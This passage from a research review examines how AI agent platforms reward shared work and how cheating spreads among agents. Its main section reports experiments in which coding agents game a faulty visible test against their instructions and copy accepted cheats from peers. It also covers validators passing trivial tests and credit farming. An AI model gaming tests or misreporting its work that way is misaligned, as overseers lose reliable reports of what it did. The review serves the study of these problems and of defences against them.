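Ye and colleagues conclude that agents earned most of their credits by publishing repeatedly, and that this led them to mass-produce assets. However, they do not give totals for each source of income, and their other figures suggest that payments for reuse could have been as large as payments for promotion, provided the Hub paid for every call. Promoting 75% of 1.59 million assets at 20 credits each would cost about 24 million credits. If agents called 2% of the assets between 247 and 648 times each, at 2 credits per call, the Hub would have paid another 16 to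 41 million credits for calls.

For most agents, though, publishing was a much safer source of income. A new asset had a 75% chance of earning 20 credits from promotion and only a 2% chance of ever earning anything from a call. Most of the assets that did earn from calls belonged to early publishers. This could explain why agents mass-produced assets, even if promotion and calls paid similar totals.

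EvoMap therefore tested a mixed scheme. Its many unused assets are not evidence for or against rewarding only adoption, because no comparable group of agents was rewarded that way. A simple test would be to withhold the 20 credits until another agent successfully reused the asset. Under that rule, 98% of the assets would have earned nothing, so agents would have had much less reason to publish in bulk. But they would also have had a new reason to find accomplices to reuse their work.

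### What EvoMap has changed

The platform has continued to grow. 机器之心's *RSI离我们有多远？* (2026), a promotional article from September, puts it at more than 357,000 agents and 4.81 million assets. That is about 13.5 assets per agent, up from 12.4 in the study, so there is no sign that agents have become more selective about what they publish. The article gives no reuse rate, but it reports tests by EvoMap's team in which agents with Genes had pass rates 8.7 to 15.5 percentage points higher than those of agents with ordinary skill documents. A well-made Gene can therefore help, but the tests don't show how good a typical published Gene is.

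EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026), the guide to its agent software, describes a validator role that is now on by default for agents connected to the Hub. Each agent regularly receives a few assets from the Hub, runs the publisher's test commands in a sandbox and reports the results. Validators that join the consensus earn credits and reputation.

This makes it harder for publishers to lie about whether their tests pass, but it does not make the tests any better. A command that prints "ok" will pass on every validator's machine. In the spring data, 54% of the Genes with test commands had only trivial ones. A validator could therefore report a pass without running anything and still agree with honest validators more than half the time. Paying validators for consensus also discourages them from reporting a fault that the others have missed.

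Another change loosened the Hub's anti-cheating rules, which now accept Capsules made from conversations without any record of a code change. EvoMap updated its software to match in June. The exception is reasonable because conversations often produce no code, but it leaves the Hub with less evidence about what an asset does.

Under EvoMap's *Reputation System*, promoted and reused assets raise an agent's reputation, which affects its GDI scores, earnings and access to bounties. An agent that gets many assets promoted on false data can therefore get later ones promoted more easily.

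### Paying only for downloads

EvoMap also has a Skill Store, whose rules are closer to a pure adoption reward. According to EvoMap's documentation from March 2026, a skill (a set of written instructions) costs 5 credits, all of which go to the author. Repeat downloads are free. To publish in the store, an author needs a reputation of at least 20 and three promoted assets, and every skill goes through automated security screening.

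Because the adopter pays exactly what the contributor earns, adopters have a reason to choose carefully, and two agents that buy each other's skills only swap credits. The scheme is vulnerable because each new agent receives 200 credits. If the store accepts them, an operator could register extra agents and have each one buy 40 of the operator's skills. Authors also keep the credits when a skill is useless, since payment depends on the download, not the result. Ye and colleagues measured the Hub, not the Skill Store, so their data cannot show whether the store's authors produce better work.

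### Other rewards and other checks

Other platforms differ in what they reward and who checks the work. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) examined the contents of ClawHub, a repository from which agents download skills. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, where agents compete to improve solutions to open mathematical problems. Asaria and colleagues built Research City, a community of about 10,000 research agents. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a testbed in which independently managed agents post scientific results on a shared board.

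| Platform | What it rewards | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| EvoMap Hub | Promotion, reuse and bounties | Mostly the publisher, and now also other agents running the publisher's tests |
| EvoMap Skill Store | Downloads | Automated security screening |
| ClawHub | No built-in payment for reuse | Security scans, with gaps |
| EinsteinArena | A place on a leaderboard | A public scoring program |
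| Research City | Proposals, before the work | Three judges beforehand, other agents afterwards |
| MACC | Results and successful reproductions | Agents that repeat the work |

### Popularity and safety on ClawHub

Hu, Shang and Zhang analysed 26,502 skills on ClawHub. Its safety signals flagged a considerable share of them as suspicious or malicious, and many other records were incomplete. Ye and colleagues summarise the study as showing that popular skills are not necessarily safe.

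Malicious skills are a problem for any reward based on adoption, even one that counts only successful uses. A skill can do exactly what it advertises while also copying its user's passwords. The adopter sees a completed task and reports a success, so the count goes up. The reward would not reflect the harm unless its designer also measured security.

The share of popular skills flagged as unsafe depends heavily on the scanner. Ye and colleagues cite an audit in which more than 90% of highly popular skills failed security checks. They also cite a comparison in which seven scanners agreed on only 0.12% of results. A high failure rate from a single scanner could therefore include many false alarms.

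*Red Skills or Blue Skills?* also trained models, with some success, to predict a skill's risk from the information available at submission. Unlike popularity, these predictions don't require anyone to install the skill first.

### Letting users rate what they use

A platform can also ask adopters to rate a contribution after using it. Almost nobody voted on EvoMap, so rating has to be effortless. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built a rating system called Cairn, which can have a small model rate each tool an agent uses (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). Cairn does not reward adoption. An unrated tool starts at 0.5, and a single rating of 0 lowers its score only to 0.458, so one hostile rater can do little damage. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so a tool has to keep performing well to keep a high score.

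In simulations, the scores identified dishonest agents well as long as most raters were honest, but failed abruptly once most were not. The system detected liars almost perfectly when agents chose peers at random. When agents refused to use any peer with a low score, detection accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the old evidence against liars faded and nobody collected more. Some adopters therefore have to keep testing work that looks bad, but a scheme that rewards agents only for their own results gives them no reason to do this.

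Warnings were also harder to find than recommendations. In Cairn's real records, a search by task description ranked the tool an agent had actually used among the top five results in 65% of cases. The rate was 34% for tools with mostly negative reports and 72% for the rest. An agent that finds no warning may wrongly conclude that a tool is safe.

### Automatic scoring on EinsteinArena

EinsteinArena scores solutions with a verifier rather than by anyone's opinion. Each problem has its own verifier, which agents can download to test their work before submitting. The leaderboard shows each agent's best score. To take first place, an agent must beat the leader by a minimum margin, so it can't win by copying the best solution and changing the last decimal place. New agents have to solve a small computational puzzle, which takes little computation for one agent but would take a lot for an operator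 registering thousands.

The platform opened on 19 March 2026, and by May its agents had found new best results for 11 of its 15 problems. The improvements ranged from a change in the eighth significant digit to a rise from 0.921 to 0.995 on a problem related to the prime number theorem. (Bianchi and colleagues also write that much better human solutions to that problem were already known, so that one may be a record only among AI systems.)

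The best-documented case is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. The previous best construction had 593 spheres, and agents on the platform looked for one with 594 by reducing a penalty for overlap. After a long period of small improvements, an agent called alpha_omega_agents found a different arrangement that cut the best penalty from 0.156 to 0.0119. Several agents refined it. An agent called KawaiiCorgi then found a faster way to shrink the remaining overlaps and noticed that many of the numbers describing the arrangement were close to integers. It made them exact integers, which reduced the penalty to zero and produced a valid construction. The researchers then had agents extend the method to 604 spheres.

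EinsteinArena ranked each agent only by its own score, so alpha_omega_agents received no reward when KawaiiCorgi built on its arrangement. Agents still reused one another's work extensively, which they could do because the platform publishes the best solutions automatically. A platform that can require agents to disclose their work may therefore not need to reward them for sharing it. But automatic publication covers only finished solutions. Agents also shared methods and partial results on the discussion boards, which helped their competitors and earned them nothing on the leaderboard.

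Bianchi and colleagues did not compare the platform with isolated agents using the same computing power, so it is unknown how much reuse helped. They also worry that a leaderboard may encourage agents to pursue quick gains instead of slower, more promising ideas.

Even in mathematics, the researchers report that they frequently had to strengthen the verifiers against invalid solutions and numerical errors. In the kissing-number problem, agents pushed the penalty so low that standard computer arithmetic could no longer distinguish a valid arrangement from an invalid one, and the researchers had to raise the verifier's precision to 80 digits. Verifiers like these are not available in fields where no program can decide whether a result is right.

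### Paying for research before the results

Research City gives out its reward, computing time, before the work begins. The human in charge, called the mayor, announces a topic and a budget, and a few hundred lead agents decide whether to submit proposals. Three judges score each proposal separately. One judges whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work justifies the computing time it would use, and the third whether it is worth the risk. The best proposals receive computing time, and each lead agent then directs a group of about a hundred others.

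This replaces the incentive to produce results that others will adopt with one to write proposals that the judges will like. Proposals are also easy to write, so the system has a flood like EvoMap's, with almost a hundred proposals for one small call. Asaria and colleagues suggest charging for applications, limiting the number from each lab or screening them before full review, but have not tested these remedies.

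The system's main advantage is that it provides computing time for checking earlier results. Some agents, called skeptics, specialise in proposals to repeat or refute those results. They compete for computing time like everyone else and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. A refutation doesn't reduce a lab's computing time, but it could affect the lab's reputation because the design doesn't specify whether a negative result counts as a success.

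In an early example from Research City, one lab tested a method for training a language model by growing it from a smaller one. It measured a small gain but could not settle whether to count the computation used to train the smaller model. A different lab, with no stake in the original figures, won funding to rebuild the experiment with that computation included. It found an advantage more than twice as large, equivalent to about 30% less computation for the same quality. Other labs tested the claim independently and did not all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it. On a platform that rewards reuse, the first paper might simply have accumulated adopters. But Research City has completed only a few rounds, and nobody has yet compared it with other ways of organising the same agents on the same budget.

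It also had a problem with attribution. One agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. Under an adoption reward, a mistake like this would send the payment to the wrong contributor.

### Paying for successful reproductions

*MACC* would reward agents after the work is done, for submitted results and, as Asaria and colleagues describe it, for successful reproductions. It would also optimise the reward rule automatically. Rewarding reproductions gives agents a reason to check one another's work, which an adoption bonus does not. But if only successful reproductions earn a reward, agents will choose to check results they expect to be able to reproduce.

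Suppose an agent spends 1 unit to repeat an experiment and earns 3 units if it gets the same result. Checking a result that is 90% likely to hold up earns 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 units on average, while checking one that is only 20% likely to hold up loses 0.4. Agents would therefore confirm what everyone already believes and ignore the doubtful results that most need checking. An agent might also report a success without repeating the experiment.

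Research City avoids this bias by giving a skeptic computing time for the attempt, whatever it finds. A platform could also give the same bonus for a failed reproduction as for a successful one. It would then have to tell real refutations from careless attempts, since an agent could collect the bonus by running the experiment badly.

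## Do good practices spread, or errors and exploits?

On EvoMap, agents could publish work that nobody had properly tested, while EinsteinArena scored every solution with a verifier. When agents copy whatever appears to work, the effects of that difference build up with every round of copying.

### A model of copying

Suppose each agent in a large group uses one of two tips, and in every round agents copy the tips in proportion to their measured success. If a share x of the group uses the cheating tip in one round, its share in the next round is

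x′ = xm₁ / [xm₁ + (1 − x)m₂]

where m₁ is the measured success of the cheating tip and m₂ is that of the honest tip. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of cheating agents to honest ones by m₁/m₂.

The cheating tip from the earlier example has a pass rate of 0.95 on the visible tests and a true success rate of 0.3. The honest tip scores 0.7 on both. The table shows what happens if 10% of the group starts with the cheating tip.

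| Round | Cheat's share, copying by pass rate | Mean pass rate | Mean true success | Cheat's share, copying by true success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 10% |
| 3 | 22% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 70% | 0.88 | 0.42 | Less than 0.01% |

The two middle columns show the results when agents choose what to copy by pass rate. A designer who tracked only the pass rate would think the group was improving, while its true success fell by more than a third. If agents instead choose by a weighted average of pass rate and true success, the cheating tip keeps spreading unless true success has a weight of at least 38%.

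The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives the general rule:

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) + E[wΔs]

Here s is the value of a practice, such as its true success rate, and s̄ is the group's average. The weight w is how often agents copy a practice, relative to the average practice. The covariance is positive if agents tend to copy the more valuable practices and negative if they tend to copy the less valuable ones. The last term covers changes in a practice's value as it spreads, for instance when a script that worked for its author fails in an adopter's project.

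In the example, the tips don't change, so the last term is 0 and the change in the group's average true success equals the covariance. In the first round, this is −0.012 if agents copy by pass rate and +0.022 if they copy by true success.

What spreads therefore depends on how a practice's value correlates with how readily agents copy it. An adoption reward strengthens this correlation if contributors improve their work in response, but weakens it, and can even make it negative, if they overclaim or fit their work to the visible tests. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) similarly concludes that when whole agents are copied according to their behaviour, what persists depends on what the selection process rewards.

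### Spread through the record and through training

When an agent picks up a cheat from a shared record, its parameters don't change, so clearing the record and starting a new conversation removes the cheat. Training does change the parameters, and a cheat it reinforces can appear in every later copy of the model, even when the record is empty.

The Price equation also applies to training. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived it for reinforcement learning, where w is the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before. A trait that isn't rewarded itself can still spread if it tends to appear in highly rewarded responses. To test the equation, they trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a user's hint, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward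 depended only on whether the answer was correct, but the model's tendency to follow wrong hints also changed, and the covariance predicted this change closely. The experiment used a single model without peers, but in an adoption scheme, any habit that often accompanies adopted messages, such as a confident tone, could spread in the same way.

Training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to its frequency multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average of all attempts, as in the earlier example of overclaiming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the same rule for a method that compares several attempts at each prompt. Training therefore strengthens a behaviour found in 1% of attempts a tenth as fast as one found in 10%, if their rewards exceed the average by the same amount. In the copying model, by contrast, the ratio of cheating to honest agents grows by 36% a round, however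 rare cheating is.

A shared record can remove this obstacle during training. Suppose examples in the record raise the share of attempts that use a cheat, π, from 1% to 50%, while the cheat's reward advantage over honest attempts stays the same. The update toward cheating is proportional to π(1 − π), because cheats make up a share π of attempts and each one's reward exceeds the average by an amount proportional to 1 − π. This product rises from about 0.01 to 0.25, so training reinforces the cheat about 25 times as strongly. After training, however, the model may cheat only when it sees examples of cheating.

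Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the causes of misaligned behaviour. In an adoption scheme, such measurements might show whether a cheat is spreading because of the adoption bonus or the reward for the task itself.

### How cheating spread among coding agents

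*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on spread through shared records. Vaid fixed the plan of each experiment in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round in which it submitted work. The agents ran on six commercial models, but about 80% used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid did not train the agents or reward them for adoption, so the experiments measure only the effect of seeing a peer's work.

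Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited code written specifically to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit a correct program or report the faulty test. It cheated if it wrote a program that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

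When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round for teams of 4 or 16, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team's instructions, 4 of 68 did. Telling agents how code was accepted was therefore enough to start the cheating, before any agent had an example to copy.

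From the second round, agents could read their teammates' previous programs, which the system had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap could come from the problems, since agents would probably cheat on the same ones even without seeing each other's work. Vaid ruled out this explanation in a later experiment by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained.

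| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example of the cheat produced most of the effect. This spread is much faster than in the copying model, where a practice with one user gains new users slowly. The cheat probably stood out because it was the only kind of program that could pass every test.

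Vaid considers whether agents copy the cheat because they treat the accepted label as permission or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Both seem to matter. Agents were much more likely to copy the same cheat when the record labelled it as accepted than when it was rejected, unlabelled, or accepted and later overturned, with an odds ratio of 22. But most agents still copied a cheat labelled as rejected. And when Vaid removed the labels but kept the sentence about what the system accepts, agents could still work out that the code would pass, and the number that copied the cheat fell only from 81 to 74 out of 84.

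Agents that had copied a cheat were also more likely to cheat on the next problem. When the same conversation continued with a new problem and an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the comparison group's 32%. The habit therefore mostly ended with the conversation. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter a long-term memory or a training set would have a lasting effect.

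To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, with no labels on the record. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Seeing honest agents fail probably also caused some of the cheating. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty.

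However, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks that worked on a different problem cheated. A planted cheat therefore does not always spread, and the evidence that cheating can spread through large networks comes from one programming problem.

The choice of model made at least as much difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The other five commercial models and two small open ones all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Ranking developers by these results would be premature, because in *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), which Vaid cites, an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

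### What an adoption reward could add

In Vaid's experiments, the system published every program automatically, and agents gained nothing when a teammate copied their programs. An adoption reward would give a cheating agent a reason to publish its method, explain it clearly and promote it. In training, the reward would also reinforce the agents whose cheats spread furthest.

Promoting a cheat that already works may not spread it much further. In one experiment, 53 of 84 teammates cheated when the cheating agent sent a message recommending its approach, and 54 cheated without the message. The larger risk is probably that more agents would look for cheats and publish them.

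The effect of the reward would also depend on how the designer measures adoption. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated after seeing an example wrote its own code. The original cheater would therefore have received no bonus if the designer had counted copied files, but a bonus for every agent it led to cheat if the designer had counted changes in peers' behaviour.

### Sharing skills and experience

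Agents also benefit from one another's good work, although the studies that show this did not reward adoption either. In *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents explored separate Minecraft worlds for 30 game days. At the end of each day, every agent reviewed what had happened, shared lessons and short programs that others could use, and kept personal memories, such as the location of its camp, to itself. The system merged written lessons from different agents every two days, but it shared programs unchanged, and only a program's author could revise or withdraw it.

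Each shared program had a count of its successes and failures, and agents saw the 20 programs with the best records, along with any that matched their current goal. Groups with this system obtained obsidian, an advanced material, with all four language models tested, and reached the Nether, a dangerous region of the game, with three of them. Agents with the system also died less often than agents without it. But the agents without it had no long-term memory, daily review or program library, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of sharing. A new group running on a different model survived longer and explored further when it started with an earlier group's knowledge, which is better evidence for sharing.

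The ShareMem study, *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), offers a cleaner comparison. Agents serving different users had either a memory of their own user's tasks or that same memory plus lessons from other users' agents. The table shows scores out of 100 without and with the shared lessons.

| Model | Using websites | Personal services | Coding over many sessions |
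|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.1 → 47.2 | 26.9 → 29.1 | 66.4 → 69.3 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.2 → 48.0 | 22.6 → 25.0 | 78.4 → 78.5 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.7 → 43.1 | 18.3 → 19.7 | 56.2 → 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3 → 47.6 | 21.9 → 23.1 | 68.1 → 69.0 |

Sharing helped in all 12 comparisons, but the gains were modest. In the personal-services test, which covers tasks such as deliveries and travel, giving Qwen its own user's preferences had already raised its score from 7.0 to 26.9. The website test also favoured sharing, because the researchers removed each agent's own experience of the site being tested. Sharing generally helped most when an agent had little relevant experience of its own.

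The results also depended on what the agents shared. ShareMem passes on procedures and a reminder of which preferences to check, but each agent looks up its own user's preferences. When the researchers also let agents see other users' preferences, labelled as hints, average scores were lower than with ShareMem for every model in both tests that involved preferences. In the coding test, Gemma's score fell to 50.1, below the 56.9 it scored with only its own user's preferences. A coding procedure may suit everyone even if its author's naming rules do not. In terms of the Price equation, such a contribution loses value as it spreads, and a count of adoptions would not reflect the loss.

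*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing among a much larger and more varied population. Between 35 and 37 agents contributed records of successful attempts at household tasks in a text game or at tasks on websites, and 34 agents could search these records. Access to the records raised success rates and reduced the number of steps. Stronger and weaker agents both benefited, and the benefit grew as more records were added.

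Kim and colleagues also trained a program to rank the records by how much they helped. For each training example, an agent attempted a task alone. It then returned to a point partway through the attempt and continued with a record from the collection. The label was

ℓ = s₁ − s₀

where s₁ is the score with the record and s₀ is the score without it. Since each score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the label is 1 if the agent succeeded only with the record, −1 if it succeeded only without it, and 0 otherwise. This is the same quantity as an outcome-weighted adoption reward for one adopter, but the researchers used it to choose what agents read and paid no contributor. A ranking program can average out luck over thousands of examples, but a reward for one contribution would need many repeated attempts. Ranking by this measure improved success further.

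### Narrower attention

Copying can also reduce the number of ideas a group considers. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 1,000 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to choose papers to read from the 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. The agents saw titles and abstracts but never read the full papers, and they could choose as many as they liked. Half also saw how many earlier agents in their community of 100 had chosen each paper.

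| | Without earlier choices | With earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen by at least one agent | 90 | 73 |
| Papers that received 80% of choices in an average community | 22.6 | 13.2 |

The ranking of papers barely changed, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two conditions. Seeing earlier choices mainly concentrated attention on papers that agents would have favoured anyway. But chance also affected which papers agents chose. In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers five false selections at the start. Later agents chose these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the others.

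An adoption reward would make such a head start valuable. The five false selections would lead to between four and five extra real ones among ten later readers. A small group of colluding agents could therefore gain even if its members adopted the work only once, as long as the designer displayed the count and did not discount their adoptions. The effect might be smaller for code, because adopters can run a program before deciding whether to keep it.

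OpenKAGE has a milder version of this feedback. When an agent searches the shared lessons, the system favours those that earlier searches have used often. With one common setting of the search formula, a lesson with a use count of 20 gets 20 times the weight of an equally relevant lesson with a count of 1. The system still picks less-used lessons some of the time. Otherwise, agents may never try a better method that arrives late.

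### Larger groups can settle on different choices

The number of agents can also change which practice the group settles on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which random pairs of agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same word and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The payoff for agreeing, which is described in the prompt, resembles an adoption reward, except that both agents earn it and neither word is better than the other.

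To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, and used these probabilities in place of the model. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there was none. For instance, Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

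Larger groups were also more predictable. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three agents settled on "African" in 60% of simulations, rising to 72% for groups of 10, 98% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. A few early coincidences can determine the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where the outcome depends on a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

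A trial with a few agents can therefore be a poor guide to how a scheme will work with thousands. If agents have even a slight tendency to copy an exploit, small groups may avoid it about half the time, while large groups nearly always adopt it. This goes beyond what Flint and colleagues tested, because their groups used copies of a single model and had nothing at stake except agreement.

Chupilkin found that visible counts made communities differ more from one another, which seems to conflict with these results. The findings may differ because a running total preserves an early accident, whereas agents that remember only five encounters soon forget it.

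### Which checks stop bad practices

In the copying model, a check that removes cheating work before anyone can copy it can stop the cheating tip from spreading even if it misses most uses of the tip. It needs to catch just over 26% of them, because the tip's effective pass rate then falls below the honest tip's 0.7. This assumes that agents never see the rejected work.

Labelling a cheat as bad but leaving it in the record offers much less protection. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected programs stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the author reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced cheating from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

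Warnings from honest agents worked better, provided they came early. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning about an accepted one. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

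The position of a warning also mattered. An honest agent's note about why it stopped had almost no effect when it appeared in the record above that agent's code.

An adoption reward could make such warnings rarer or more common, depending on what counts as adoption. Suppose ten agents read the record and each adoption earns 0.1. At the rates above, the cheat's author would earn 0.76 without a warning and 0.15 with one. If the designer counts only reused code, the agent that posts the warning earns nothing. If the designer rewards changes in behaviour, that agent earns 0.61, because the warning stops about six agents from cheating. But an agent could earn just as much by posting a false warning about a rival's good work, so the designer would also have to check whether warnings are true.

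An agent can also test a practice before relying on it. Hu and Huang (2026), in *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution*, built a program that repairs a failed task one step at a time. It finds the step that went wrong, borrows a replacement from an earlier solution, and tries it on a small part of the data. It then checks the complete task against an independent calculation. The program reuses an action from the start of later tasks only after the action has contributed to two fully accepted tasks and scored at least 0.7 on

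q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

where s and f are its recorded successes and failures. Two successes give 0.75, which is enough. Adding one failure lowers the score to 0.6, and the action then needs two more successes to qualify again.

In simulated reporting tasks, this program solved all 600 new combinations of familiar steps, while one that copied whole solutions solved 6%. Another program that repaired individual steps with simpler rules for reuse also solved all 600, so the score threshold did not improve success on these tasks. When the tools' meanings changed, small trials raised success from 24% to 70%, but a version that ignored earlier solutions and tried every option itself reached 79%. Copying can therefore be worse than starting over when conditions have changed. The experiment used no language models and no group of peers, and the program received unusually clear information about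 which step had failed.

These systems differ most in what a contribution must do before other agents rely on it.

| System | Condition for sharing, ranking or reuse | Would the cheating tip meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid's shared record | The code passes the visible tests | Yes |
| OpenKAGE | The program has a good record of successes | Yes, if passing visible tests counts as success |
| ShareMem, in the personal-services test | The lesson comes from a fully successful task | Yes, if passing visible tests counts as success |
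| Multi-Agent Transactive Memory | The record comes from a successful attempt and ranks higher if it helps others succeed | Yes, if passing visible tests counts as success |
| Hu and Huang's program | The action contributes to two tasks that pass an independent check | No, if the check measures true success |

OpenKAGE, ShareMem and Multi-Agent Transactive Memory select work by its success, as Vaid's record did. They probably spread useful practices because success was harder to fake in their tasks. An agent either obtains obsidian or it doesn't, whereas a program can pass a faulty test without solving the problem. The same sharing system could therefore spread exploits efficiently in a setting with weak tests.

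For code, Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes tests that agents cannot see, and giving honest agents a chance to warn the team before it is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but none of the 17 experiments tested this.
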